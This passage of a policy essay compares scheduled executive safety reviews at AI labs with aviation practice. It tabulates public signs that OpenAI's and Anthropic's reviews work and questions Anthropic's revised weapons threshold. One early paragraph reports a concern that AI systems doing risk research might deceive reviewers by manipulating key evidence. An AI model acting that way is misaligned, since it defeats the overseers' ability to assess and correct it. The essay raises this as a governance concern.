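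However, some faults last much longer than a model, as the contractors' missing filters did. Problems with permissions, monitoring and communication can persist through several model releases. A scheduled review suits these problems well because finding them doesn't require a new scientific method.

An AI system, unlike an aircraft, could alter the evidence that executives use to review it. In its RSP, Anthropic warns that AI systems might come to do much of the research behind risk assessments while being highly capable of deception. It recommends that developers then consider carefully whether the systems have manipulated key evidence. If executives rely on AI-written summaries of how AI behaved, they will need at least some evidence gathered independently by people.

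The comparison holds best for the basic procedure. A person with authority can examine evidence on a fixed date, order a change and check the result, even without accident statistics. Schuett makes a similar case for internal audit, arguing that developers should follow existing best practices in risk governance rather than reinvent them. The comparison is much weaker for deciding how much risk is acceptable. An airline's chief executive can judge a risk against decades of accident data, but an AI executive cannot show from experience that the remaining risk of catastrophe is low, even after an exemplary review.

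### Signs of a working review

Outsiders cannot attend these reviews, but they can look for effects that a review held only as a formality would be unlikely to produce. The table shows what was public in early December 2026.

| Sign | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders delay something costly because of what a review found | Partly: two delays known from testimony, without details | Partly: a six-week delay in November, with no known link to a Risk Report |
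| Later reports account for earlier actions, including missed deadlines | Not public | Public for roadmap goals |
| Leaders correct their own earlier judgements | Partly: it announced a rewrite of its framework | Public: it revised a February risk rating in August |
| Outsiders see the executives' evidence and publish disagreements | Assessments announced in November | Partly: METR disagreed in public, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence |
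| The company regularly publishes a count of incidents and near misses | Individual cases only | Individual cases only |
| Staff or computing power moves to a problem that a review found | Not public | Not public |

Corrections and admitted mistakes deserve extra weight, because a company that cared only about appearances would leave them out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) was sceptical of the reports at first but came to value them because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts it could have withheld. This view assumes that Anthropic is not leaving out the worst facts without saying so.

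An outside review is also more informative when readers know what the reviewer saw. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February Risk Report, states that METR saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, read a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

It is a bad sign when a company changes a threshold as its models approach it, unless it has a good reason. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old one covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, The Next Web reports, Anthropic wrote that its models might significantly help such people but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said it made the change to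 track the danger more closely, and the new threshold may do that. But its models might well have met the old one, and the public cannot tell how hard the directors questioned the change before approving it.

Meeting dates, attendance lists and certificates are much weaker signs, since a ritual review produces them too. Following one known fault, as an aviation inspector might, is probably more useful. When Anthropic publishes its next Risk Report, readers can check whether it explains how the repair to the contractors' filters has held up, and whether anyone has looked for the same gap among other groups of users. OpenAI has not published a date for a similar account of the warning signs its staff missed before July.
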